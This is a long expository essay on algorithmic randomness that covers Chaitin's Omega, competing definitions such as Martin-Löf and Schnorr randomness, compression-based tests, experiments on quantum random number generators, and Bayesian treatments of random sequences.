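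The proof uses the first n digits of Omega to work out which programs of up to n digits halt. We run all programs side by side, adding up the weights of those that halt, until the total reaches the number given by those n digits. No other program of up to n digits can halt later, since it would add at least 1/2^n and make Omega too large. We can therefore list every string these programs print, then print one that isn't on the list. That string needs a program of more than n digits. If a much shorter program could produce the first n digits of Omega, adding a fixed amount of code to it would give a program of at most n digits that prints this string, which is impossible. Omega therefore meets the Levin–Schnorr condition.

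So a random sequence can be defined in one sentence. Every sequence that is random for a fair coin also contains local patterns, such as a run of a million 0s, infinitely many times. "Patternless" can only mean that the sequence has none of the regularities that a Martin-Löf test can detect.

Omega is also close to being computable. As more programs halt, our running total approaches it, and each digit eventually settles on its final value, although no program can determine when. Daniel Osherson and Scott Weinstein argued in 2008 that a truly random sequence shouldn't have this property, and that Martin-Löf's definition is therefore too weak.

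### How strict to be

The main alternatives, from weakest to strictest, are these:

| Notion | What the sequence must do |
|---|---|
| Kurtz random | Belong to every probability-one set that a program can specify by listing strings |
| Schnorr random | Pass every Martin-Löf test whose sets have exactly computable probabilities |
| Computably random | Keep the capital of every exactly computable martingale within some bound |
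| Martin-Löf random | Pass every Martin-Löf test |
| Weakly 2-random | Pass even the tests whose probabilities shrink to 0 at no known rate |
| 2-random | Pass every Martin-Löf test that a program with a halting oracle could specify |

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A halting oracle determines whether any given program will halt. A program that could consult it would compute Omega, so Omega isn't 2-random. Each notion in the table is strictly stronger than the one above it, yet a fair coin has probability one of producing a sequence that satisfies all six. Franklin and Porter (2020), in *Key developments in algorithmic randomness*, trace the variety to the natural question of whether Martin-Löf's definition stays the same if we modify a technical detail, which it often doesn't.

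Osherson and Weinstein favour weak 2-randomness and support it with a game. A learner sees a whole sequence, which is then hidden. The learner next sees a sequence one outcome at a time, and after each outcome says whether this seems to be the original. The learner identifies the original if the original would get infinitely many yeses and the set of all sequences that would get infinitely many yeses has probability zero. A sequence is weakly 2-random exactly when no computable learner can identify it. Omega is identifiable, because a learner can keep improving an approximation to it and say yes whenever the approximation matches a longer initial stretch of the revealed sequence than before.

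Zaffora Blando replies that the result depends on what counts as success for the learner. If the learner must say yes at every point from some stage on, which is arguably closer to what we mean by learning, the unidentifiable sequences are the Kurtz random ones. Kurtz randomness is the weakest notion in the table, and Omega satisfies it. Choosing a stronger notion doesn't remove the original complaint either. Some 2-random sequences can be approximated digit by digit by a program with access to the halting oracle, just as Omega can be by an ordinary program. Requiring randomness relative to a stronger oracle would exclude these sequences but still admit others that can be approximated using that oracle.

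### Schnorr's objection

Schnorr thought that Martin-Löf's definition was too strict. A program can list the strings in a Martin-Löf test even when we can never calculate the probabilities of the test's sets. Similarly, we can find better and better lower estimates of the corresponding bettor's capital but may never know how close they are, so a gambler who has to put down a definite stake can't follow the strategy. For Schnorr, the statistical properties with physical meaning are "those properties that can be established by statistical experience". On this view, we should count a sequence as random if no effective process would ever show that it isn't.

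Schnorr requires more than an exactly computable martingale, because such a martingale might win too slowly for anyone to notice. He defines a sequence as non-random if the capital of some computable martingale keeps reaching a target that rises without limit on a computable schedule. This agrees with the definition by tests in the table. It still counts the sequences we worked through earlier, including Ville's, as non-random, because the sets in the tests they fail all have exactly computable probabilities.

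The drawback is that there is no universal Schnorr test. Suppose there were one, and consider a set in it with probability at most 1/2. Since we can calculate probabilities exactly, we can build a sequence one outcome at a time, always choosing a continuation that keeps the probability of ending up in the set below 3/4. The sequence never enters the set, because that probability would then be 1. So the sequence passes the test, and a program can print it. But every computable sequence fails the Schnorr test that lists its own beginnings, so the test we started with isn't universal. This argument doesn't work against a universal Martin-Löf test, because we can only estimate the probabilities from below, so we can't tell which continuation keeps the probability under 3/4.

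The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons to resist Schnorr's conclusion. An arbitrary test with computable probabilities may still be far beyond what a person could grasp, and in general we don't assume that a property is present only where someone could get good evidence of it. Schnorr randomness also handles independence badly. If we split a Martin-Löf random sequence into its odd and even places, knowing all of one half doesn't help us predict the other. But there is a Schnorr random sequence for which a program given either half can compute the other.

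The encyclopedia puts most weight on Yongge Wang's result that some Schnorr random sequences aren't collectives in Church's sense. For each of these sequences, a computable selection rule picks out a subsequence in which the frequency of 1s doesn't approach 1/2. The gaps between the tosses it picks may be unpredictably long, so the profits from betting on them follow no computable schedule. The result is consistent with Schnorr's standard of evidence, but it is awkward for a definition meant to rule out successful gambling systems.

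Another reply accepts much of what Schnorr says. Zaffora Blando describes a result by Samuel Buss and Mia Minnes, who characterised Martin-Löf randomness using betting strategies that are fully computable but probabilistic, meaning the bettor may use chance to decide how to bet. Their result makes it harder to argue that Martin-Löf's definition is unrelated to anything a gambler could do.

### Whether one definition is correct

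The Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis says that a sequence is random in the intuitive sense if and only if it is Martin-Löf random. It is modeled on the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a person following fixed rules could calculate exactly what a Turing machine can compute. Mathematicians accept the Church–Turing thesis largely because several very different definitions of computability turned out to be equivalent. Jean-Paul Delahaye defended the Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis in 1993 and 2011. The usual argument for it is that definitions of randomness based on tests, compression and betting also turned out to be equivalent, despite starting from different ideas. *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness* (2016) adds that many properties of Martin-Löf random sequences match what we intuitively expect.

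This agreement doesn't single out Martin-Löf's definition. Zaffora Blando points out that Schnorr and Kurtz randomness also have equivalent definitions in terms of tests, compression and betting. The compression definition of Schnorr randomness, for example, uses only computers whose halting programs have a computable total weight. Zaffora Blando suspects that the argument from agreement seemed so strong because Martin-Löf randomness was the first notion for which such equivalences were proved. Computability is different, because the serious proposals for defining it didn't lead to a series of equally well-supported rivals.

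Porter (2012), in *Mathematical and Philosophical Perspectives on Algorithmic Randomness*, asks what the intuitive notion of randomness is. To defend one definition as correct, we would need an account of that notion precise enough to rule out the others. Porter calls this the Justificatory Challenge, and concludes that no definition both gives a definite collection of random sequences and captures everything mathematicians have found significant about randomness. In *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016), Porter proposes judging a definition by how well it captures a notion of typicality, in the sense used by theorems that hold "almost everywhere", or with probability one.

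One such theorem is that a function whose total rise and fall is finite has a well-defined slope at almost every point. If we treat sequences as the binary digits of numbers between 0 and 1, the Martin-Löf random numbers are exactly those at which every computable function of this kind has a slope. A similar theorem for a narrower class of functions gives the Schnorr random numbers instead. Each definition specifies how much randomness a particular theorem needs, and neither theorem seems more fundamental than the other.

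The encyclopedia rejects the thesis less readily, partly because few people would have connected randomness with slopes. But this reply relies on the same unexplained intuitions, which shows how hard Porter's challenge is to meet. Martin-Löf randomness is still a good default, even if it isn't the only correct definition, because it has a universal test and treats independence properly. Other purposes may call for other notions, as theorems about Bayesian convergence do.

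### Why the outcomes can't decide

Barrett and Huttegger (2019) argue in *Quantum Randomness and Underdetermination* that we can't determine by experiment which kind of randomness nature produces. They imagine measuring the spin of one particle after another, recording 1 for up and 0 for down. According to quantum mechanics, each result has a probability of 1/2 on every measurement.

No program can correctly decide whether such a sequence is Martin-Löf random, even if it can look up any outcome. Suppose a program outputs yes for some random sequence. It must do so after reading finitely many outcomes, perhaps the first thousand. It will then also output yes for the sequence with the same thousand outcomes followed by 0s forever, which is not random.

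Knowing in advance that the sequence is at least Schnorr random doesn't help. Suppose we take a sequence that is Schnorr random but not Martin-Löf random, and put the same thousand outcomes in front of it. Adding finitely many outcomes doesn't change whether a sequence is random in either sense, so the new sequence is still Schnorr random but not Martin-Löf random, yet the program classifies it as Martin-Löf random. Any finite record can therefore be the start of a Martin-Löf random sequence or of one that is only Schnorr random.

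Barrett and Huttegger then describe a peculiar law of nature under which we should expect the outcomes to be Schnorr random but not Martin-Löf random. A fair coin would produce such a sequence with probability zero. They claim that a Bayesian who gives this law any positive credence could never get evidence that favors ordinary quantum randomness over it, at least with ordinary computing power.

As stated, the law doesn't give a probability to any finite string, so a Bayesian has nothing to update on. If we add probabilities for finite strings, outcomes can count for or against the law. For example, if the law requires one particular sequence, the first wrong outcome refutes it. More generally, if two measures give probability 1 to sets that don't overlap, an agent who divides their credence between the two will, with probability 1, become ever more confident in the true one.

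But no computable measure could serve as the peculiar law. If one did, a program could find, for every n, a finite set of strings with fair-coin probability below 1/2^n and probability above 1 − 1/2^n under the law. From these sets we could construct a Schnorr test that the law's sequences would fail with probability one, so they wouldn't be Schnorr random after all. An agent limited to computable measures therefore can't formulate the peculiar law as a hypothesis to test. Barrett and Huttegger see no reason to think that quantum outcomes fit either definition exactly, because both depend on what programs can compute, which may have no connection with physical laws.

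## What can be said of a finite record

Every record we can collect is finite, so we never observe a sequence's tail, meaning all its outcomes after a given point. Whether a sequence is random depends only on its tail. Adding finitely many outcomes to the front doesn't change whether it is random, so a random sequence can begin with a million heads.

Yet a million heads in a row would convince anyone that a coin isn't fair. In *Quantum Random Number Generators*, Galvão, de Lima and colleagues (2026) call the compression criterion unsuitable for practical use because it concerns infinitely long sequences. The criterion does have this limitation as a yes-or-no question about sequences, but compression also gives a measure that applies to finite strings.

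### Randomness deficiency

The randomness deficiency of a string is its length minus the length of the shortest program that prints it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls this "randomness discrepancy". A string of a million heads has a deficiency of nearly a million. By the Levin–Schnorr theorem, a sequence is random if the deficiencies of its beginnings never exceed some constant. The constant can be as large as we like, so a random sequence can start with a million heads.

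A large deficiency is evidence against a fair coin because there aren't enough short programs to go round. Suppose we choose a decompressor, which is any program that turns input strings into output strings, before tossing the coin 1,000 times. There are 2^901 − 1 possible inputs of 900 bits or fewer, and each produces at most one output. So at most 2^901 − 1 of the 2^1000 possible records can come from inputs that short. The probability that a fair coin gives us one of them is below

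2^901 / 2^1000 = 1/2^99,

or about 1 in 600 billion billion billion. In general, the probability of saving at least d bits is below 1/2^(d − 1), so a saving of 11 bits is enough to reject the fair coin at the 1/1024 level.

This bound applies to the probability of such a record if the coin is fair. The probability that the coin is fair given the record is a different quantity, and to find it a Bayesian would also ask how probable the record is under other hypotheses.

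The argument works for any decompressor. Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability*, considers tossing a coin a million times and compressing the result with the program gzip. However often we repeat this, we will never shorten the file by more than 1%, because fewer than one string in 2^10000 can be compressed that much. Shen thinks this deserves to be called a law of nature, since we can check it by experiment like any other.

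### Choosing the decompressor afterwards

The bound fails if we choose the decompressor after seeing the data. For any record, we can write a decompressor that prints that record when its input is the single digit 0. The record then compresses from 1,000 bits to one, but this is no evidence about the coin.

It would be too strict, though, to ignore every pattern we notice only after the experiment. Shen imagines someone pointing out afterwards that every third outcome alternates between 0 and 1. A record of 1,000 outcomes has 333 such places, and the first determines the other 332, so a fair coin does this with probability 1/2^332. We should still reject the fair coin, because the pattern is simple enough that we could have thought of it beforehand. Suppose we count as simple any pattern we can state in 50 bits or fewer. There are fewer than 2^51 of these. If each were as improbable as this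 one, the probability of seeing at least one would be below 1/2^281, so noticing the pattern afterwards weakens the evidence but still leaves it very strong.

Program length on a universal computer includes this correction automatically, because the program has to contain the decompressor. If the decompressor takes 50 bits to specify and its input takes 900, we save only 50 bits on a 1,000-bit record. The tailor-made decompressor saves nothing, since it contains the whole record.

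But this only moves the choice to the universal computer, and we could build a computer afterwards with any record we like stored in it. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, quote Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable choices would give complexities differing by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits hardly matters for the text of *War and Peace*, Kolmogorov's example, but it could cancel a deficiency of 100 in a record of 1,000 tosses. With short records, we therefore have to choose the computer in advance too.

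We also have to consider what we already knew. If today's tosses exactly repeat a disorderly record from last week, nobody will believe that they came from a fair coin, even if no short program prints them. Shen handles this by measuring the length of a program that can use last week's record as input.

### Why we can refute randomness but not certify it

Anyone can confirm that a short program prints a record by running it. Failing to find such a program doesn't prove that none exists. We can't settle the question by calculating the length of the shortest program, because no algorithm can do this for every string.

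To see why no algorithm can calculate the complexity of every string, suppose one could. We could then write a program that goes through all strings in order, calculates the complexity of each, and prints the first one that needs more than a million bits. This program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print.

Chaitin applied the same reasoning to mathematical proof. A program can go through the proofs of a consistent theory strong enough for ordinary mathematics, in order, looking for a proof that some particular string has complexity above a million. If it finds one, it prints that string and stops. Again the program is too short to print such a string, so there is no such proof. As *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) states the theorem, every such theory has a constant C for which it can't prove that any particular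 string has complexity above C. Infinitely many strings are incompressible, but the theory can prove this for only finitely many of them.

A compression program therefore gives at best an upper limit on complexity. *Strengthening the No-Go Theorem for QRNGs* (2025) uses a standard compression method to estimate the complexity of quantum bits, but a better compressor may shorten a string that this one can't. We can still be confident that a record is incompressible if we already know that a fair coin produced it, since more than 99.9% of strings have a deficiency below 11. That confidence depends on our knowledge of the coin, and examining the record alone couldn't justify it.

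### Digits of π and pseudorandom strings

A short program that generates a record can easily be missed. *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (Abbott, Calude and colleagues, 2018) describes a box that prints the binary digits of π, starting from the ten-billionth. The output passes all the standard statistical tests, so someone who didn't know how the box worked would take it for an excellent source of random bits. But a short program can calculate π, and specifying the starting point takes only 34 more bits. A million digits from the box therefore have a deficiency of nearly a million.

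Engineers usually check random number generators with a battery of such tests. *Quantum Random Number Generator (QRNG)* (2025) reports that a 50-gigabyte file from a quantum device passed every test in Dieharder, which has more than 31 tests, at the 1% level. Passing is weak evidence of randomness, because the digits of π and the output of good software pass too. A single failure is also weak evidence of a defect, because if 31 independent tests each reject a fair coin 1% of the time, the coin will fail at least one of them about 27% of the time.

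A pseudorandom generator is software that imitates random outcomes. It starts from a short string, the seed, and follows a fixed rule. Galvão and colleagues give a toy example that stores three digits. At each step it shifts them one place to the right, dropping the last. It then puts a 1 in front if the old first and last digits differed, and a 0 if they matched. Starting from 101, it goes through 010, 001, 100, 110, 111 and 011, then returns to 101 and repeats. Practical generators store far more digits and take far longer to repeat, but a short program with the right seed can still print their entire output.

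Shen describes a generator that turns a seed of 1,000 bits into 10 billion bits. The output's deficiency is nearly equal to its length, but without the seed we may be unable to discover this. Most experts believe that certain calculations are easy to do and hard to reverse, though nobody had proved this when Shen wrote. If they are right, there are generators for which any simple, fast test passes almost the same share of outputs as of all strings of that length. The result of such a test is then no reason to favor a fair coin over the generator. Shen adds that the whole world might run on simple laws and a starting state of a few thousand bits, and that observers with our computing power would never find out.

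### Experiments on quantum devices

A quantum random number generator repeatedly measures a quantum system, for example by sending photons at a half-silvered mirror and recording which way each one goes. For some devices, it can be proved that an endless run would give a sequence that no program can print. *Strong Kochen-Specker theorem and incomputability of quantum randomness* (2012) notes that this is a stronger claim than incomputability with probability one, which also holds for a fair coin. The proof depends on physical assumptions, one of which is that if repeated measurements gave a computable sequence, the measured values must have existed beforehand. The proof also doesn't establish what a finite record should look like. The sequence could start with a billion 0s, according to *How Random Is Quantum Randomness?* (2009).

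Calude, Dinneen and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability*, nevertheless looked for a difference in finite records. They took ten strings of 2^32 bits (about 4.3 billion) from each of five sources: two quantum devices, the programs Mathematica and Maple, and the digits of π. An entropy test and a test using prime numbers showed no significant differences. The clearest difference was in how evenly short blocks such as 01 and 110 occurred. Their frequencies were, on average, 3.5 to 8 times as uneven in the quantum strings as in the computable ones.

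We would expect uneven counts from slightly biased hardware, though Calude and colleagues present them as evidence of incomputability. Another of their tests also suggests bias. It measures the distance between the highest and lowest points of a walk that moves one step up for every 1 and one step down for every 0. For a fair coin, the average distance at this length is about 105,000 steps. The three computable sources were closer to that figure, averaging between 82,000 and 125,000, than the quantum devices, which averaged 153,000 and 211,000.

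Later experiments used a test more closely related to compression. To check whether a number n is prime, we can draw candidates between 1 and n − 1 and do a quick calculation with each. If n is composite, at least half of the candidates show that it is, and if n is prime, none of them wrongly indicates that it is composite. A composite number therefore passes the test on k fair draws with probability at most 1/2^k. The strings of draws that let a composite n pass are rare, and a program can list them, so we can describe any of them briefly by giving n and the string's position in the list. Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved that no composite number passes if the string is long enough and its deficiency small enough.

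Abbott and colleagues built four tests on this idea and applied them to 80 strings of 2^26 bits (about 67 million) from each of six sources, one of them quantum. Two of the tests showed no significant differences. In another, the quantum strings seemed to do better than most of the others. The researchers then swapped the 0s and 1s, which doesn't affect whether a string is compressible, and the quantum strings did worse by about the same amount. The difference had come from a small bias in the device. The remaining test gave an ambiguous result, and the researchers found no conclusive evidence of incomputability.

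Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer (2021), in *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability*, repeated the tests on strings 25 times as long, 100 from each of two quantum and four software generators. They found no difference that pointed to incomputability. One of their quantum devices was slow, so they made each of its strings by repeating a 64,000-bit stretch more than 26,000 times. These strings have deficiencies of more than 1.6 billion, yet they did no worse than the others on two of the four tests. A test that can't detect repetition on this scale is unlikely to detect a good pseudorandom generator.

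In *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?* (2023), Agüero Trejo, Calude and colleagues claim the first provable advantage for quantum bits. They took ten strings of 2^32 bits from a quantum device and ten from each of two software generators, then counted how often a composite number went undetected. The number 9 went undetected an average of 536 times per string with the quantum device, against 266 and 260 with the software generators. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0047, against a threshold of 0.005).

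But incompressible strings are supposed to let fewer composite numbers escape. Agüero Trejo and colleagues argue that a better source supplies more distinct candidates, and so more chances for a rare escape. That explanation fits badly with the previous experiment, by Kavulich and colleagues, whose average escape rate included a quantum generator. At that rate, 9 would escape about 258 times in a string of this length, so the doubling sets this device apart from another quantum source as well as from software.

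Bias may have caused the observed doubling. In this test, the number 9 escapes only when successive three-bit blocks are all 000 or 111, and such blocks are more common when 0s and 1s are uneven. If one outcome occurs 57% of the time, the chance of twelve independent blocks of this kind in a row roughly doubles. The device made reading errors, typically identifying its three energy levels correctly 95%, 88% and 78% of the time. These figures don't show that bias caused the observed doubling, but a computable source with enough bias could produce the same result.

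Even a clear difference between quantum and software strings would not have shown that the quantum source is incomputable. Every finite string is the beginning of some computable sequence, and a difference from the output of a few generators doesn't rule out all the others. *Quantum Mechanics and Algorithmic Randomness* points out that a computer simulation of quantum physics, run with a good pseudorandom generator, would have the same observable statistics as a real quantum system.

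Experiments on the output can still find faults. Abbott and colleagues mention a commercial quantum generator that was officially certified as passing the standard tests on 1,000 samples of a million bits each. Longer samples, of 2^32 bits, revealed a slight bias and slight correlations between bits.

*Testing the 3D QRNG by Undoing* (Agüero Trejo, Calude and Stoica, 2026) proposes testing the device instead of its output. Each photon would pass through the generator's optical circuit and then through a second circuit that reverses the first. If both work as designed, the photon returns to its initial state, which is much easier to check than randomness. The method would miss any error that the two circuits share. Even a circuit that passed would give an incomputable sequence only if the theorem's physical assumptions are true.

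## How a Bayesian judges the same sequence

A statistician can reject the hypothesis that a coin is fair without proposing an alternative, if the tosses produce one of a set of improbable results chosen in advance. A Bayesian can't, because a Bayesian's credence in a fair coin falls only if some rival hypothesis made the outcomes more probable and the Bayesian gave that rival some credence beforehand.

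Bayesians compare two hypotheses with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the outcomes under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. They multiply the prior odds by the Bayes factor to get the new odds. If a fair coin is at first 10 times as probable as a rival hypothesis, and the outcomes are 50 times as probable under the rival, then the rival becomes 5 times as probable as the fair coin.

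### Three strings of 100 tosses

"The coin is biased" is too vague to be a rival, because it doesn't give any string a probability. We also have to say how probable each bias is. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace spread credence evenly over all biases from 0 to 1. If θ is the probability of a 1, a string with k 1s and m 0s then has the average probability

∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^m dθ = k! m! / (k + m + 1)!

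For 100 tosses, this gives each number of 1s from 0 to 100 a probability of 1/101, divided equally among the strings with that number of 1s. It also implies that after k 1s in n tosses, the credence that the next toss will be a 1 is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

Suppose first that all 100 tosses land heads. Laplace's prior gives this string a probability of 1/101 and the fair coin gives it 1/2^100, so the Bayes factor is about 1.26 × 10^28 in favor of Laplace. Someone who began with odds of a trillion to one in favor of the fair coin would still have to abandon it. Any sensible test would also reject the fair coin.

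A patternless string with fifty 1s and fifty 0s favors the fair coin over Laplace's prior by about 8 to 1. A fair coin produces exactly fifty 1s about 8% of the time, whereas Laplace's prior gives this count a probability of just under 1%, and both divide the count's probability equally among its strings. Laplace's prior does worse because it puts most of the credence on lopsided counts that didn't occur. A test would only fail to reject the fair coin here, but a Bayesian counts the string as positive evidence that the coin is fair.

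The two procedures can also conflict. If a million tosses give 501,000 heads, a test at the 5% level rejects the fair coin, which strays this far only 4.6% of the time. But the Bayes factor favors the fair coin over Laplace's prior by about 108 to 1, because most biases fit this result far worse than 1/2 does. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. Even the best-fitting bias, 0.501, is favored over the fair coin by only 7.4 to 1. A large enough Bayes factor against a hypothesis, however, is also grounds for rejecting it by a test. If we fix the rival in advance and the coin is fair, the probability that the Bayes factor ever reaches 1,000 in the rival's favor is at most 1/1,000, for the same reason that a bettor at fair odds is unlikely to multiply their capital by 1,000.

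The third string is 101010..., alternating for all 100 tosses. It has fifty 1s and fifty 0s, so the calculation is the same as for the patternless string, and the Bayes factor again favors the fair coin by about 8 to 1. Laplace's rule still gives a credence of 51/102, or 1/2, that the next toss will be a 1. Yet a fair coin alternates for 100 tosses with probability 1/2^99, so anyone testing for alternation would reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

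### Exchangeable credences

The Bayesian misses the alternation because both hypotheses are exchangeable. Barrett and Chen (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, define credences as exchangeable if reordering the outcomes of a finite string never changes its credence, so 110, 101 and 011 must have equal credence. The Bayes factor between two exchangeable hypotheses can therefore depend only on the number of 0s and 1s.

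An agent with exchangeable credences needn't treat the tosses as independent. After ten 1s in a row, for example, an agent with Laplace's prior has a credence of 11/12 that the next toss will be another 1. Bruno de Finetti's representation theorem states that any exchangeable measure on sequences is an average of Bernoulli measures, and that only one weighting of the biases produces it. Laplace's prior weights the biases uniformly. The theorem also implies that an agent with exchangeable credences is certain that the frequency of 1s will approach a limit, and that the weights are the agent's credences about what this limit will be.

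The theorem requires the agent's credences to be exchangeable over infinitely many trials. Suppose we shuffle one red card and one black card and turn both over. Red then black is as probable as black then red, so our credences are exchangeable. But no average of Bernoulli measures matches them, because every Bernoulli measure gives some probability to getting the same color twice. Vovk (2025), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, gives an example with 1,000 tosses. If exactly 500 land heads, and we chose this result in advance as our test, we can reject the hypothesis of independent tosses with a single bias at the 5% level, since even the most favorable bias produces it only 2.5% of the time. Yet an exchangeable measure could give the same result probability 1. Over infinitely many trials, every exchangeable measure is an average of Bernoulli measures.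 If every Bernoulli measure gives a set of sequences a probability of at most 5%, so does every exchangeable measure, and any test that rejects independent tosses with a single bias also rejects exchangeability, and vice versa.

Each Bernoulli measure gives probability 1 to the set of sequences that are random for it. As Barrett and Chen point out, an exchangeable agent is therefore certain that the sequence will be Martin-Löf random for some bias. The sequence 101010... isn't random for any bias, because its frequency of 1s is 1/2, which rules out every bias except the fair coin's, and it fails the fair coin's tests. So the agent starts with zero credence that the tosses will alternate forever, and no finite run of alternating tosses can raise it.

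### Adding hypotheses about order

One repair is to give a little credence to the hypothesis that the tosses alternate. Suppose an agent gives it one part in a million, leaving open whether the first toss is a 0 or a 1, and divides the rest equally between the fair coin and Laplace's prior. Each alternating toss after the first doubles the odds of "alternates" against the fair coin. "Alternates" becomes more probable than the fair coin at the 20th toss, and after 100 tosses it is about 10^24 times as probable as the other two combined.

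But an agent can't add every pattern individually. Barrett and Chen describe a more general remedy: mixing exchangeable credences with credences that depend on the first outcome and on how often each outcome follows itself or another. Suppose we spread credence evenly over the probability that a 1 follows a 0, and independently over the probability that a 0 follows a 1. The alternating string then has a probability of 1/5,100, about 2.5 × 10^26 times its probability under a fair coin, even though we never considered alternation specifically. This prior fails to detect the pattern in 00110011..., however. All four transitions occur about equally often in that string, as they would with a fair coin, so the Bayes factor favors the fair coin by about 32 to 1.

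Individual tests have the same weakness, since a test for alternation would also miss 00110011.... Martin-Löf solved this by combining all the tests into one. A Bayesian can similarly combine all the rival hypotheses.

### The universal mixture

Ray Solomonoff proposed such a combination in 1964 as a way to predict any computable process, and Levin later made it precise. Hutter and Muchnik (2006), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, write one version of this universal mixture as

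M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x),

where x is a string, ν ranges over the hypotheses, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program for ν. Simple hypotheses therefore get more weight than complicated ones, but none gets zero.

The mixture also includes hypotheses that are not computable measures. A program only has to approximate the probabilities from below, and they may add up to less than 1, as if the tosses might stop. We need these looser requirements because we can't always tell which programs define a proper measure. But we can run any program and ignore the parts of its output that would make the total probability too large, much as Martin-Löf did with his list of tests.

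Levin's theorem says that a sequence is Martin-Löf random for a computable measure μ if and only if there is a constant c such that, for every n,

M(first n outcomes) ≤ c × μ(first n outcomes).

In other words, the Bayes factor in favor of the mixture over μ never exceeds some limit.

We can see why this is true by comparing a bettor's capital with a Bayes factor. The earlier bettor who staked everything on 0 at the even places had a capital of 2^n after 2n outcomes. The hypothesis that the even places are always 0 and the odd places are fair tosses gives those outcomes a probability of 1/2^n, against 1/2^(2n) for the fair coin, so its Bayes factor is also 2^n. Every betting strategy corresponds to a rival hypothesis in this way. If a sequence fails a Martin-Löf test, the capital of some strategy that we can approximate from below grows without limit, and so does the Bayes factor of the corresponding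 rival. The mixture gives that rival a fixed positive weight, so the mixture's Bayes factor also grows without limit.

The proof of the converse follows the earlier argument that turned a martingale into a test, with the mixture's Bayes factor replacing the bettor's capital. Any sequence on which the Bayes factor is unbounded fails the resulting test.

Suppose a Bayesian divides their credence equally between μ and the universal mixture. Their credence in μ never falls below 1/(1 + c) if the sequence is random for μ, and tends to zero if it isn't. A Bayesian who considers every rival that an algorithm can specify therefore eventually abandons μ on exactly the sequences that fail Martin-Löf's tests.

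The mixture can also handle strings like 00110011.... If a 50-bit program can specify the hypothesis that 0011 repeats forever, that hypothesis has weight 1/2^50. After 100 outcomes, the Bayes factor against the fair coin is at least 2^100/2^50 = 2^50, or about 10^15. Its logarithm is roughly the string's randomness deficiency, so here too the choice of universal computer can matter a great deal for short records.

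### What the mixture costs

No program can calculate the universal mixture to whatever accuracy we want. A program can find better and better lower estimates, but we may never know how close they are. We can therefore establish that the Bayes factor against the fair coin is large, say at least 10^15, but we can't in general establish that it is small. This is the Bayesian version of being able to refute randomness but not certify it.

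*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) proves that no computable measure stays within a constant factor of every computable rival. To see why, take any computable measure as the prior and build a sequence one outcome at a time. At each step, estimate the prior's probabilities for the next outcome and choose an outcome with probability below 2/3. At least one always exists. A program can print this sequence, so the hypothesis that predicts it with certainty is computable. But the prior's probability for the first n outcomes is below (2/3)^n, so the Bayes factor against the prior grows without limit.

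Hutter notes that we can rescale the universal mixture so that its probabilities add up to one, but then we can no longer approximate it from below. An agent's prior cannot both be computable and compete with every computable hypothesis.

### Random relative to one's own prior

An agent's prior is a measure, so a sequence can be random or non-random relative to it. By Levin's theorem, a sequence is random relative to a computable prior if no component of the universal mixture assigns the sequence's initial segments probabilities that exceed the prior's by an unbounded factor.

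Even a reasonable prior can fail this standard on an ordinary sequence. Laplace's prior, for example, fails it on any sequence that is random for the fair coin. When the counts are exactly level, the Bayes factor in favor of the fair coin is about 8 after 100 tosses, 80 after 10,000 and 800 after a million. Imbalances in the counts slow this growth but don't stop it, so the sequence isn't random relative to Laplace's prior. The all-0 sequence isn't either, because the hypothesis "always 0" gains a Bayes factor of n + 1 after n tosses. Randomness relative to one's prior is therefore a stricter requirement than good prediction, since Laplace's rule predicts well on both sequences. Its credence that the next toss is 1 approaches 1/2 on the first and 0 on the second.

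Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir V'yugin proved a theorem in 1993 that explains these examples. *On empirical meaning of sets of algorithmically random and non-random sequences* (V'yugin, 2008) restates it for any computable weighting of the biases. A sequence is random for the mixture if and only if it is random for some bias that is itself random relative to the weighting. Under Laplace's uniform weighting, a bias is random if its binary digits are random for a fair coin, and the digits of 0 and 1/2 are not. Someone who expects the tosses to be random relative to Laplace's prior therefore expects the coin's bias to be random in this sense. An agent who thinks the coin might be exactly fair should give that possibility its own positive weight, and then every sequence random for the fair coin is also random for the mixture.

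V'yugin also shows that careful weighting doesn't always work. He constructs a program that takes fair coin tosses as input and, with probability close to 1, prints a sequence that is random for some bias. That bias isn't random relative to any computable weighting, so whichever one the agent had chosen, the sequence wouldn't be random relative to the resulting prior. He concludes that the Bayesian approach can't cover every case that might arise. The practical harm may be slight, because an agent using Laplace's rule would still learn the bias.

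Vovk and V'yugin assumed that the probabilities of the outcomes can be computed from the unknown parameter (here the bias). Takahashi (2017), in *Bayesian definition of random sequences with respect to conditional probabilities*, starts instead with a single computable measure over pairs of a parameter and a sequence. He shows that the theorem can then fail if "random" means random for the measure that the sequence's parameter determines.

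We can apply his counterexample to Chaitin's Omega. We choose a point between 0 and 1 at random and take its binary digits as the outcomes. A program produces rising approximations to Omega, and the parameter records which approximation is the first to exceed the point, or "never" if none does. The mixture is the fair-coin measure, so the digits of Omega are random for it. Their parameter is "never", and under that parameter the points are spread evenly between Omega and 1. For each n, a program can list the intervals that run from each approximation to 1/n beyond it. Together these intervals cover Omega, but "never" gives positive probability only to the part of them above Omega. That part is at most 1/n wide, so its probability shrinks to zero as n grows, and Omega fails the test. Omega's digits are not random for any other parameter's measure either, even though they are random for the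 mixture.

Takahashi solves this by calling a sequence random given a parameter when the pair is random under the joint measure. With this definition, the theorem always holds. For coins with an unknown bias, the two definitions agree.

The agent's prior may differ from the measure that governs the outcomes. Vovk (1986) proved in *On a Criterion of Randomness* that if both are computable and the sequence is random with respect to both, their forecasts eventually agree.

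### Whether chance is an artefact of credence

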